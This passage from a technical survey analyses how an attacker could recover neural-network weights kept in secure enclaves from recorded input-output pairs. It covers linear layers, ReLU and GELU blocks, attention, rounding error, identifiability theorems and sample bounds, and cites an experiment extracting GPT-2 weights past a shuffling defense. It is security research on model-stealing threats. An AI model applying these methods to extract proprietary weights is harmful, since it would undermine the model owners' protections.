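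With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time and visits a quarter of the positions. Groups split the channels into separate sets, and each output channel depends only on the input channels in its own set. Grouping makes recovery easier because each system has fewer unknowns. With 64 groups, each kernel has nine weights and a bias.

Under the threat models described earlier, the attacker can work out these settings. If unsure, the attacker could try each plausible combination of kernel size, stride and padding, and keep the one that gives no error on extra input-output pairs.

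### Stacked linear layers

Now put two linear layers in the enclave with nothing between them. The output is

y = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

Two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them are equivalent to a single linear layer with the weight matrix W₂W₁. The input-output pairs determine this product and the combined bias, under the same condition as before. That is enough to make a working copy of the block. However, no number of pairs can determine the owner's individual matrices, because replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the product unchanged.

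Two stacked 3×3 convolutions act like one 5×5 convolution. With 64 input channels, the combined convolution has 25 × 64 + 1 = 1,601 unknowns per output channel. If both layers use padding, the outermost ring of outputs follows a slightly different rule, because the second layer fills its border with zeros where a true 5×5 convolution would have computed values. Excluding that ring leaves 900 equations per image, so the attacker needs at least two images. Adding linear layers to an enclave therefore makes the problem a little larger, but it is still a linear system.

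### Why low rank does not reduce the count

Some linear layers have far fewer free parameters than weights. For example, companies often fine-tune a public model by adding a low-rank correction to its weight matrices. An attacker who knows the public matrix can subtract its contribution from each output and solve for the correction alone.

Suppose this correction has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, no bias, and rank 16. It is then a product UV, where U has 16 columns and V has 16 rows, and it has 2 × 4,096 × 16 − 16² = 130,816 free parameters. Each input-output pair supplies 4,096 output numbers, which suggests that about 32 pairs should be enough.

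That estimate is too low by a factor of 128. Every output is a combination of U's 16 columns, so once the attacker has seen 16 independent outputs, they know the 16-dimensional space that contains all the others. Each further output then supplies 16 new numbers, not 4,096. V has 16 × 4,096 unknown numbers, so recovering it takes 4,096 pairs.

Halikias and Townsend note that dividing the number of parameters by the number of equations gives a valid lower bound only when the matrix entries depend linearly on the parameters. The entries of a convolution matrix do, but those of UV are products of parameters. Halikias and Townsend also prove that fewer than N input-output pairs never determine an N×N matrix known only to have rank k or less. *Operator learning without the adjoint* (2024) states this result for the extreme case of N − 1 matrix-vector products.

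Halikias, Hochstenbach and Townsend (2026), in *Transpose-free linear algebra*, extend this to attackers who can choose each input based on earlier answers, use randomness, and settle for an approximation. Their proof uses a matrix with random numbers g₁, …, g_N in the first row and zeros elsewhere. Each product with an input x gives one number, g · x. After N − 1 products, at least a whole line of possible vectors g remains, and the chance of picking the right one is zero. The best rank-k approximation of a rank-k matrix has no error, so any rank-k approximation whose error is within a constant factor of the best must be exact. An algorithm that succeeds two times out of three on every matrix therefore needs at least N products.

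The count of 32 would be right if the attacker could also feed a vector v into the layer's output side and read Wᵀv. Halikias and Townsend show that 16 products in each direction can suffice for rank 16. Inference never computes Wᵀv, but training does, because the gradient at a linear layer's input is Wᵀ times the gradient at its output. If an enclave returned these gradients so that the untrusted side could train earlier layers, an attacker could steal low-rank corrections with far fewer queries.

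An attacker can learn some facts about the layer early. A language model's final layer turns a short vector into one score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so all the score vectors lie in a space with no more dimensions than the short vector. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo until they stopped filling new dimensions, and estimated the short vector's dimension at 4,096. In the rank-16 example, the outputs would stop filling new dimensions after 16 pairs. The attacker would then know the rank and the space of possible outputs, but not which input leads to which output.

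### Inputs that fill only part of the space

Halikias, Hochstenbach and Townsend describe every matrix that fits a given set of input-output pairs. Each one must agree with the true matrix on all linear combinations of the recorded inputs, but can do anything in the directions perpendicular to them. They also show that the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. If v is perpendicular to every recorded input and u is any output vector, adding τuvᵀ to the weights changes no recorded output, however large τ is.

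For example, suppose the input coordinates x₁ and x₂ are always equal in ordinary use. The layers 3x₁ + x₂ and 4x₁ then give identical outputs on every ordinary input, but on the input (1, 0) they give 3 and 4.

If ordinary text produced activations that filled only 200 of a layer's 768 dimensions, even a million input-output pairs would leave 568 degrees of freedom in each output neuron's weights. The replacement would still be exactly right on every new input from those 200 dimensions. By the previous section's measures, it would have zero error on held-out pairs, perfect agreement and no change in loss, though its weights could be far from the original's. The difference would appear only when an input pushed an activation outside those 200 dimensions, as an adversarial image might.

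One case of this kind is built into many transformers. Layer normalization subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Before the learned step, the coordinates of every vector add up to zero, so the vectors lie on a flat surface. The learned step tilts and moves this surface but keeps it flat. When a 768-input layer with a bias directly follows a layer normalization, as in GPT-2, its inputs therefore never span the 769 dimensions, counting one for the bias, that a unique solution requires. Natural inputs leave one number per neuron undetermined. This doesn't affect a working copy, because every vector leaving the normalization lies on the surface.

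When many solutions fit, least-squares software often returns the one with the smallest weights. An attacker who knows the public model behind a fine-tuned one can do better by fitting only the difference from the public weights. This gives the matching solution closest to the public model, which is a good guess if fine-tuning changed little in the unseen directions, though the observed pairs can't confirm it.

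### Rounding

Activations rarely lie exactly on a flat surface. More often they extend far in some directions and very little in others, which makes the computer's rounding matter. The condition number of X measures this unevenness. *Seven Sins of Numerical Linear Algebra* (2022) defines it as the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Singular values measure how far the recorded inputs extend in a set of perpendicular directions, so a condition number of 10,000 means the inputs extend 10,000 times further in the longest direction than in the shortest.

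The University of Illinois' *Condition Numbers* gives the standard bound for a system of linear equations:

relative error in the solution ≤ condition number × relative error in the data

A 32-bit number has a relative rounding error of up to 5.96 × 10⁻⁸, according to *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018). Multiplying this by 10,000 gives an error of about 6 parts in 10,000, which is accurate enough for almost any use of stolen weights. This error is relative to the size of the whole weight vector, so the smallest individual weights may be much less accurate.

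The same condition number is a serious obstacle for the many models that run in 16-bit formats. The rounding error of fp16 is 4.88 × 10⁻⁴, so the bound on the relative error becomes 4.88, or nearly 500%. The rounding error of bfloat16 is 3.91 × 10⁻³, which gives a bound of about 39. The attacker can't fix this by solving the equations in higher precision. Driscoll and Braun note in *Conditioning of linear systems* that the loss happens when the computer stores the data, so it doesn't depend on the algorithm.

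These are worst-case bounds. *Instability in the normal equations* works through a small least-squares problem in 64-bit arithmetic where the bound is 4 × 10⁻⁹ and the actual error is 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹, about 350 times smaller. Extra input-output pairs also reduce the error, because rounding errors in different pairs are mostly unrelated and partly cancel. As a rule of thumb, using a hundred times as many pairs cuts such errors by a factor of ten.

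A careless method can do avoidable damage. *Seven Sins of Numerical Linear Algebra* warns against forming XᵀX, the matrix in the normal equations, because its condition number is the square of X's. For 10,000 that is 100 million, which leaves no correct digits in 32-bit arithmetic. QR factorization, which splits X into a matrix with perpendicular columns and a triangular one, avoids the squaring. (In 64-bit arithmetic, either method copes with a condition number of 10,000.)

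The weight errors are largest in the directions where the inputs vary least, which are also the directions that affect the output least. If the inputs vary by only 0.001 in some direction, a weight error of 0.1 there changes the outputs by about 0.0001. Poor conditioning is therefore a bigger problem for an attacker who wants the weights than for one who wants a copy that works on ordinary data.

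Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, ran the linear solve on real transformers with shuffled activations. They studied cryptographic systems in which the user's machine computes the nonlinear functions and so sees the vectors entering and leaving every linear layer, but in a random order that changes on every run. To undo the shuffling, they sent the same prompt repeatedly. The protocol's random rounding changed the activations only very slightly between runs, so the team could match coordinates by their nearly equal values. More than 98% of the matches were correct.

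That trick produces a very badly conditioned system, because all the inputs are nearly the same vector. Li, Wang and colleagues used 16 times as many queries as the largest layer dimension, which came to 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. They also discarded every singular value smaller than 10⁻⁷ times the largest. Keeping more of them improved the weights up to a point, after which rounding errors made them worse. In most cases the recovered weights differed from the originals by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², up to a reordering of rows and columns. Coarser rounding sometimes gave better weights, because it made the repeated inputs more varied.

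Small weight errors added up and made the copies worse at predicting text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 31.81 to 44.46 for the copy of Pythia-70m and from 21.11 to 47.92 for the copy of GPT-2, which are increases of about 0.33 and 0.82 in loss. At most six minutes of further training brought perplexity down to 32.43 and 21.15. An attacker who could read unshuffled activations from varied text would have a better-conditioned system and should need fewer input-output pairs, though the experiment didn't test that.

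The paper misleadingly ties the number of queries to the rank of the weight matrix. GPT-2's second feed-forward layer has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so its rank is at most 768, but recovering it takes 3,072 independent inputs. The experiments avoided this problem by basing the number of queries on the largest dimension.

### A linear layer followed by a ReLU

Suppose the enclave holds one linear layer and the ReLU after it, so that y = max(0, Wx + b). As in the earlier example with the output (0, 4), a positive number gives an exact equation for its neuron, while a zero gives only an inequality. The attacker keeps the positive pairs for each neuron and solves a separate system for each one:

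w · x + b = y, for all pairs in which this neuron's y is positive

A neuron with 768 inputs needs 769 independent pairs in which it was active. If it is active on 10% of inputs, that takes about 7,690 pairs on average, and about half of such neurons would fall slightly short at that number. With 9,000 independent pairs, or 18 texts of 500 tokens, almost certainly all of a layer's 3,072 neurons would have enough. For the convolution above, a channel active at 10% of positions needs about 5,770 positions, or six images.

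The least active neurons determine how many input-output pairs the attacker needs. Recovering a neuron active on 1% of inputs takes about 76,900 pairs. A neuron that never fired in the recordings gives no equations, so the attacker can only set its output to zero, which will be right on most similar data.

Treating the zeros as exact equations would distort the weights, because a neuron whose true sum was −3 would enter the system as 0. Yu and colleagues do this in their image reconstruction when they run out of positive outputs and still get recognizable pictures, but an attacker who wants exact weights should wait for more positive pairs. The inequalities are more useful as a check, since correct weights must satisfy all of them.

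This works because the attacker can see each neuron's output. If a second weight matrix follows the ReLU inside the enclave, the attacker sees only mixtures of the neurons' outputs and can't tell which neurons were active. The next section covers this case. Hardware that exposes every layer's output removes this difficulty, as a later section describes.

### GELU, normalization and residual connections

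A known function at the block's entrance doesn't hinder the attacker. If the enclave applies a ReLU and then a linear layer, the attacker applies the ReLU to the recorded inputs and solves the linear problem. At the exit, recovery depends on whether the attacker can undo the function. Yu and colleagues list the inverses of two older activation functions, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. Both are one-to-one, so every output gives an equation unless rounding has made it equal to the function's limit. For example, the sigmoid of 20 is stored as exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point.

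GPT-2 and many later models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is slightly harder to invert. It multiplies the weighted sum z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For positive z it rises steadily, so each positive output has one possible sum, which the attacker can find numerically. As z falls below zero, the output dips to about −0.17 at z = −0.75 and then climbs back towards zero, so an output of −0.115 could come from a sum of −0.3 or about −1.39. The attacker can solve for the weights from the positive outputs, as with ReLU, then use those weights to choose between the two candidates for each negative output. Using both positive and negative outputs could bring the count below 7,690 for a neuron that is rarely positive, because a GELU output is seldom exactly zero. The curve is flat near the bottom of the dip, so small rounding errors in the output there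 become large errors in the sum.

Batch normalization, common in image models, scales and shifts each channel by fixed numbers once training is over. It can therefore be merged into the convolution next to it, so a block of convolution, batch normalization and ReLU is still one linear layer with a ReLU. The attacker recovers the merged weights but cannot separate the convolution's weights from the batch normalization's parameters.

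Layer normalization at the entrance also merges into the following layer. The attacker can compute the subtraction and division from the recorded input, and the learned scales and shifts combine with that layer's weights. Layer normalization at the exit is harder to handle because it removes the average and the overall size of each output vector, which adds two unknowns per pair. If the learned scales and shifts are public, the system is still linear in all the unknowns, and each pair supplies 768 equations for its two extra unknowns. Counting equations suggests that one or two pairs beyond 769 would be enough to determine the weights up to an overall factor and a shift common to all the neurons, both of which the normalization removes anyway. If the scales and shifts are secret too, the unknowns multiply one another and the linear solution no longer applies.

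The same reasoning applies if the enclave multiplies each output by a fresh random factor, the variation on SOTER's method considered earlier. Each input-output pair then adds one unknown but provides 768 equations. For a linear layer, counting equations again suggests that recovery needs about one extra pair.

The softmax, which turns a model's final scores into probabilities, also discards one number per input-output pair, because adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Finlayson and colleagues remove this unknown constant by taking the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting their average, which makes the output linear again. If an enclave holds a model's last layer and returns every class probability, as in one setting tried with DarkneTZ, an attacker can recover that layer up to a shift that never affects the probabilities. If the enclave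 returns only the label, each query gives a set of inequalities, as a silent ReLU neuron does.

With a residual (skip) connection, the attacker can subtract the visible input to get the layer's output alone, so y = x + ReLU(Wx + b) is no harder than the ReLU case. If layer normalization follows the addition, the attacker can't subtract first because the normalization removes the scale of the sum. When the layer has no ReLU, the sum is linear in x, so they can solve for I + W instead, where I is the identity matrix.

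## Proofs about what pairs can determine in a nonlinear block

Solving for one neuron at a time no longer works when a second weight matrix follows the nonlinear function inside the enclave. For a block with one hidden layer of m neurons, the output is

y = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c

Here σ is the nonlinear function, wᵢ and bᵢ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron i, aᵢ is the vector of its outgoing weights, and c is the output bias. GPT-2's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, have this form with GELU as σ.

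With unlimited pairs and no rounding error, the attacker would know the output for every possible input. Mathematicians have studied since the early 1990s whether this would determine the weights. It can't determine them completely, because some changes to the weights, called symmetries, don't change the function. A network is identifiable if its function determines its weights up to the symmetries shared by all networks of its kind.

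### Symmetries of a hidden layer

The neurons in any hidden layer can be reordered without changing the block's output. ReLU neurons can also be rescaled as described earlier. Tanh neurons can't be rescaled, but their signs can be flipped. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weights a computes the same function as one with −w, −b and −a. The same flip works for sigmoid neurons if the output bias is adjusted by a constant, because the sigmoid's values at z and −z add up to 1.

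Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, describe a less obvious symmetry of ReLU, GELU, softplus and SiLU (the last two are also smooth relatives of ReLU). Each of these functions is the sum of z/2 and an even function, meaning one with the same value at z and −z. ReLU, for instance, is z/2 + |z|/2. Subtracting cancels the even part:

σ(z) − σ(−z) = z

Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias therefore subtracts a(w·x + b) from the block's output. The attacker would notice this linear term if only one neuron flipped. If several neurons flip together and their linear terms cancel, nothing changes except perhaps the output bias. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, give a small example:

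ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1

Both sides equal 2 at x = 3 and at x = −2. Between 0 and 1 both equal 0, although the two neurons on the left are off and the two on the right are on. An attacker whose copy matches the block on every input could still be wrong about which inputs activate a neuron. If the block also has a learned linear layer running alongside the hidden layer, that layer can absorb the term left over from flipping a neuron's sign, so input-output pairs cannot determine the sign of any neuron.

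### What an over-wide copy can contain

An attacker who knows the width of the shielded layer may still train a wider student, because wider students reach low error more easily. Martinelli and colleagues base a recovery method on this, and a later section covers their experiments. A student with spare neurons can match the teacher exactly in infinitely many ways. The table shows the main types of neuron such a student can contain, with examples for the one-neuron teacher 2·ReLU(x − 1).

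| Type | Incoming weights and bias | Outgoing weights | Example | Joint contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate | Copied from one teacher neuron | Add up to the teacher neuron's | 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) + 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) | The teacher neuron |
| Zero | Arbitrary, but the same across the group | Add up to zero | 4·ReLU(x + 3) − 4·ReLU(x + 3) | Nothing |
| Constant | Zero weights, any bias | Arbitrary | 2·ReLU(0·x + 5) | 10 |
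| Linear | One vector and its opposite | Add up to zero | 2·ReLU(x + 4) − 2·ReLU(−x − 4) | 2x + 8 |

Adding the first three examples and an output bias of −10 gives a five-neuron student that computes the teacher's function. The linear group makes a stranger student possible:

2·ReLU(1 − x) + 2·ReLU(x + 4) − 2·ReLU(−x − 4) − 10

At x = 3 this gives 0 + 14 − 0 − 10 = 4, and at x = −6 it gives 14 + 0 − 4 − 10 = 0, both the same as the teacher. None of its three neurons has the teacher's weights, but one of them must switch at x = 1, because a sum of ReLUs that all switch elsewhere has no corner there.

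Martinelli and colleagues build on a 2021 proof by Şimşek and others, which covers networks with one hidden layer, no biases and an activation function that has no symmetry around zero. In that setting, every neuron in a zero-error student is either a copy of a teacher neuron or a zero neuron, and each teacher neuron is copied at least once. The catalogue above extends the result to networks with biases and to the common activation functions, where the copies may have reversed signs or different scales. An attacker with an exact over-wide student can merge the duplicates, delete the zero groups and move the constants into the next layer's biases. If the owner's block contains redundant neurons, the same clean-up gives the attacker a smaller block than the one in the enclave.

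### Uniqueness theorems

The oldest results concern tanh networks. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) credit Sussmann (1992) with conditions under which a minimal network is unique. A network is minimal if no smaller one computes the same function, so it has no duplicate, zero or constant neurons. With one hidden layer of tanh neurons, only the order and signs of the neurons can still vary.

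Fefferman (1994) extended uniqueness to tanh networks of any depth, using complex analysis. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021) summarise his theorem in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*. If two such networks compute the same function and meet a few generic conditions that almost all weights satisfy, they have the same architecture and the same weights up to order and sign. So in principle an attacker wouldn't need to know the number of layers or their widths in advance.

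The output of a ReLU block is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where some neuron switches on or off. A neuron in the first hidden layer switches along the flat surface w·x + b = 0, and crossing this surface changes the slope by the matrix awᵀ. The position of the surface gives w and b up to a common factor, and the change in slope then gives a. But a neuron with −w and −b produces the same surface and the same change, so the attacker must still find out which side the neuron is active on. Each wrong guess leaves a linear term in the output, and wrong guesses go unnoticed only if their linear terms cancel.

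Stock and Gribonval prove an exact criterion for one hidden layer. The network is identifiable from some bounded region of inputs if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

- No two neurons are "twins", meaning that the incoming weights and bias of one are a multiple of the other's. Twins share a crease.
- No group of neurons has matrices aᵢwᵢᵀ that add up to zero. A single neuron with zero outgoing weights counts as such a group.

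Their example above breaks the second condition because its two matrices are −1 and 1. Either condition fails only through an exact coincidence, so a one-hidden-layer network with random real-valued weights is identifiable with probability one. The criterion applies to networks of any width.

With more hidden layers, the attacker must also work out which crease belongs to which layer. A second-layer neuron's crease bends where it crosses a first-layer crease, so only first-layer neurons should produce completely flat ones. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues recover the first layer from the flat creases, remove it and repeat the argument on the rest. They need four conditions:

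- Each hidden layer's weight matrix has independent rows, so no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it.
- Every hidden neuron switches somewhere inside the region of inputs that the attacker observes.
- Wherever a neuron switches within that region, the final output's slope can register the change.
- The creases of later layers never join up into a complete flat surface.

The third condition fails in the two-layer network ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − 1 − a), which equals ReLU(x − 1) for every positive a. The first neuron switches at x = −a, but the second neuron is off there, so the switch does not affect the output.

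The theorem compares two networks that both meet its conditions. An attacker could check that the copy meets them, but would have to assume that the shielded block does. The first condition excludes networks that widen, such as GPT-2's feed-forward block, which goes from 768 numbers to 3,072. That block also uses GELU, while these proofs concern ReLU.

Phuong and Lampert studied ReLU networks whose layers never widen and whose input and hidden layers have at least two neurons. They proved that each such architecture has weights for which any other generic weights giving the same function, even on a small patch of inputs, must be the same up to the order and scale of the neurons. Grillo and Montúfar later removed the restriction on widening, proving that every architecture with at least two neurons in its input and hidden layers has a whole region of identifiable weights, not just isolated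 examples.

Grillo and Montúfar also construct a region of minimal networks that are not identifiable, so removing every redundant neuron from a deep ReLU network doesn't guarantee that its weights are unique. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) had already shown that networks with extra symmetries are not vanishingly rare. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), nobody had yet given a general description of equivalent weights for more than one hidden layer. Whether a deep block's weights are unique therefore depends on their values, and this matters only to an attacker who wants to read the weights.

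### Neurons that never switch in the data

Real pairs cover only the inputs that occur, so they may not determine a network's outputs elsewhere. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give the example of a one-neuron network, ReLU(x + a) − a, observed only at inputs of 1 or more. At those inputs it outputs x for every positive a, so no number of pairs from that range can distinguish a = 1 from a = 100. At x = −5, however, the two networks output −1 and −5.

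Now suppose 500 neurons of a ReLU block are on for every input that the attacker records. Together they add

(Σ aᵢwᵢᵀ)x + Σ aᵢbᵢ

to the output, which is one linear layer. The pairs can determine that layer, given the rank condition of the previous section, but not how the 500 neurons divide it among themselves. Stacked linear layers hide their separate matrices in the same way. The attacker can simply leave out any neuron that is off for every recorded input.

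Any set of always-on neurons with the same total gives exactly the right output on new inputs from the same region, so the copy stays accurate on the observed kind of data, as with linear layers whose inputs fill only part of the space. The copy can be wrong only when an input, such as an adversarial image, pushes a neuron across a crease that ordinary inputs never reach.

Students trained on such data also have neurons of this kind, which Martinelli and colleagues call "offbound" neurons. They appear in students with nearly zero error, and their switching points lie outside the range of the data, so they act as linear or constant terms.

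Smooth activation functions escape this problem in theory. GELU is never exactly linear, and for functions of its type, the values on any small patch determine the function everywhere. But rounding removes this advantage. At z = 6, GELU differs from z by about 6 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 1/80 of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size. A GELU neuron whose sum always exceeds 6 is therefore as hidden as an always-on ReLU.

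### Attention layers

An attention head scores a pair of token vectors x and x′ as xᵀQKᵀx′, where Q and K are the query and key matrices. The score depends only on the product QKᵀ, so replacing Q with QG and K with K(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves it unchanged for any invertible matrix G. This leaves 64² = 4,096 numbers undetermined in a head with 64-dimensional queries, compared with just the scale in a ReLU neuron. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists a similar freedom between each head's value matrix and its share of the output matrix, and the freedom to reorder the heads. In an attention layer of GPT-2's size, with 12 such heads, the query-key and value-output freedoms add up to 98,304 undetermined numbers among about 2.4 million weights.

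*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) uses a 2025 theorem by Tran and colleagues to prove that a single layer has no other freedom as long as its heads have distinct score matrices QKᵀ (it does not consider reordering). The result also covers grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. If an attacker can see the output for every possible sequence, the weights of a single attention layer in an enclave are therefore essentially unique.

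Identifiability is harder to prove for stacks of attention layers. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) still called it an open problem for nonlinear attention. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves it for stacks of single-head softmax layers with no mask, no skip connections and nothing between the layers. For almost all weights, the function the stack computes determines the product L of all the value matrices, and each layer's score matrix as it acts on the original input vectors.

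The proof begins with sequences in which every token is the same vector m. Attention only averages the value vectors, so it changes nothing here, and the output is Lm. Varying m gives L. Konda then takes two slightly different tokens, m + εz and m − εz, where ε is small. The first layer shifts their average by an amount proportional to ε², which depends on that layer's score matrix M₁. It also pulls the tokens together, so the remaining difference is proportional to ε³. The second layer starts from that smaller difference and shifts the average by an amount proportional to ε⁶, and the third by an amount proportional to ε¹⁸. Because these shifts have different powers of ε, one can recover the layers in order, subtracting the effects of the known layers each time.

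With ε = 0.1 those powers are 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸, and the last is too small to register in 64-bit arithmetic when added to a number near 1. Konda tested a related case in which every weight was known except one factor in the final layer. When the noise in the output rose from about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, the typical error in that factor rose from 0.5% to 131%. If one layer makes all the tokens identical, the later score matrices have no effect, so no input can reveal them. Skip connections can counteract this collapse, but Konda leaves them and multiple heads to future work, so the theorem doesn't yet cover a real transformer block.

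### From uniqueness to recovery

Proving that a network's parameters are unique doesn't make them easy to find, just as knowing that a large number has only one prime factorization doesn't make it easy to factor. The uniqueness theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also requires knowing the output throughout a solid region of inputs, which contains infinitely many points. They wrote in 2021 that they knew of no proof of global uniqueness from a finite set of inputs for deep ReLU networks.

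Grillo and Montúfar show that a ReLU architecture with at least two neurons in its input and hidden layers can reveal as many independent numbers as it has parameters, minus one for each hidden neuron. With 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs, that is 4,719,360 numbers. Each pair supplies 768, so an attacker needs at least 6,145 pairs to determine them all. This doesn't show that 6,145 pairs are enough. Stock and Gribonval prove that at most (768 + 1) × (3,072 + 1), or about 2.4 million, suitable inputs are enough to distinguish the weights of a one-hidden-layer network of this size, without twins or dead neurons, from all nearby alternatives. But the suitable inputs depend on the weights, which the attacker doesn't know, and the proof doesn't exclude distant alternatives.

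Finding the weights is a separate problem from whether the pairs determine them. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022) note in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* that recovering weights from finitely many pairs is NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method does it quickly for every network. Their guarantee requires smooth activation functions, random weights and inputs that the attacker chooses.

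Uniqueness also applies only to a perfect fit. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a theorem that, for any architecture with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer, there is a sequence of networks whose outputs uniformly approach those of the all-zero network while the weights needed to produce them grow without limit. An attacker who reaches a small regression error can therefore have weights far from the owner's, even when zero error would guarantee a match.

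## Proved bounds on samples and computing time

An attacker with recorded pairs from a nonlinear block needs enough pairs to rule out wrong replacements and enough computing time to find a right one. Learning theorists have proved bounds on both, mostly for inputs drawn at random from some distribution, which is the closest match to passive pairs. In the standard setting, called PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct"), the learner must, with high probability, return a function whose average error on new inputs from the same distribution is below a chosen ε. The function can take any form, so the learner doesn't have to recover the weights.

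### Counting equations for one block

A block of GPT-2's size, with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs, has 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 weights. At 768 equations per pair, recovering them takes at least 6,144 pairs, which an attacker could collect from 13 texts of 500 tokens. (The 6,145 in the previous section also counts the biases and leaves out one free scale per ReLU neuron.)

This number is only a floor, because some equations may repeat what others already imply. The rank-16 layer described earlier seemed to need 32 pairs and actually needed 4,096. Random inputs add another problem, which Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, illustrate with three neurons:

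F(x) = ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU((u + v)·x)

When u·x and v·x have the same sign, the terms cancel and F is zero. If the angle between u and v is 0.001 radians, only about one random input in 3,100 gives a nonzero output, so the attacker could record a thousand pairs and see only zeros. This can happen even when x has two coordinates, where the three neurons have nine weights and three free scales and counting parameters suggests that six pairs are enough. Because the angle can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of random pairs can guarantee a small error relative to the size of F's outputs. Diakonikolas and Kane use absolute error instead and limit the total size of the outgoing weights.

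The lower bound also applies only to an attacker who wants all the weights. If the recorded activations spanned only 200 of the 768 input dimensions, the outputs would depend on only 200 numbers per incoming weight vector, and the lower bound for a copy that is exact on ordinary inputs would drop to 3,872 pairs.

### How capacity grows with width and depth

Capacity bounds give a number of pairs that is enough even in the worst case. The VC dimension of a network with a yes/no output is the largest n such that, on some set of n inputs, the network can produce all 2ⁿ patterns of answers by varying its weights. The pseudodimension extends this to a network that outputs a number, by treating "above or below a threshold" as the answer. If the number of pairs is a large enough multiple of the dimension, any student that fits them all is also accurate on new inputs from the same distribution. The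 multiple depends on the accuracy wanted. A student trained on far fewer pairs than the dimension can fit every pair and still be wrong on new inputs.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, consider networks with W weights and biases, L layers, and an activation function made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. They prove that the largest capacity of such a network satisfies

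c · W·L·log(W/L) ≤ capacity ≤ C · W·L·log W

where c and C are constants. Width enters mainly through W. Doubling the hidden layer of the block above doubles its weights, so the bound slightly more than doubles. Depth enters twice. In a stack of equally wide layers, doubling the number of layers doubles both W and L, so the bound roughly quadruples, while the number of pairs obtained by counting equations only doubles. A finer version of the upper bound counts each weight once for every layer from its own to the output, so the weights nearest the input contribute most.

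Depth matters because a deep network can store answers in the binary digits of its weights. In the networks that Bartlett and colleagues construct for the lower bound, the first layer selects a weight, such as 0.1011, and later layers read its digits a few at a time. More layers can read more digits, so each weight can hold more answers that a student would have to learn one by one. In practice, weights have few digits, which limits this storage. A network with W weights of 16 bits has at most 2¹⁶ᵂ possible settings, and producing 2ⁿ patterns takes at least 2ⁿ settings, so its capacity can't exceed 16W at any depth.

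The theorem covers networks with one output, so this estimate uses a single output neuron of the GPT-2-sized block, with ReLU in place of GELU. That neuron depends on about 2.4 million weights and biases. The explicit form of Bartlett and colleagues' upper bound gives a capacity of at most 89 million, and the 16-bit limit lowers this to 38 million. Collecting 38 million pairs would require about 76,000 texts of 500 tokens and about 230 gigabytes of storage, and the same pairs would serve for all 768 output neurons. This is over 6,000 times the floor of 6,144 pairs, partly because the bound uses only one output number from each pair instead of 768. The bound must also hold for the worst possible weights. The calculations in the next section drop this requirement.

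Yang, Srebro and Li (*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, June 2026) extended the bound to transformers that read T tokens. The capacity is at most of order L·W·log(TW), and they constructed transformers that nearly reach it. Length affects the bound only through the logarithm. For 2.4 million weights, going from one token to 500 raises the logarithm from about 21 to 30, or about 40%. Capacity depends on length because a single attention step can look up one of T positions, which is enough to retrieve about log₂ T stored answers.

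This result assumes hard attention, in which each token attends only to the positions with the highest score. Real models use a softmax, which spreads attention over all positions. Yang and colleagues avoid it because a softmax can simulate a sigmoid neuron, and capacity bounds for sigmoid networks are much worse. Their transformers also have no layer normalization. They output a single answer from the last token, so a whole text counts as one example, whereas an attacker at an enclave boundary sees a vector for every token.

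### Where the computing time goes

Having enough pairs guarantees that a student that fits them is good, but the attacker still has to find one. The difficulty is working out which hidden neurons were on for each recorded input. If the attacker knew this, a series of linear programs (optimization problems with linear constraints, which computers solve efficiently) would give the weights. Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff (2018), in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*, give an algorithm that tries the possibilities. For k neurons, n pairs and outputs that span k dimensions, each neuron's on/off pattern across the pairs is one of roughly nᵏ candidates. With 6,144 pairs, that is about 38 million candidates for two neurons and about 10³⁸ for ten.

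If the outputs span fewer than k dimensions, the problem is NP-hard for worst-case inputs, even with two neurons. Theorists therefore usually assume easier inputs, most often Gaussian ones, whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

### Algorithms for narrow hidden layers

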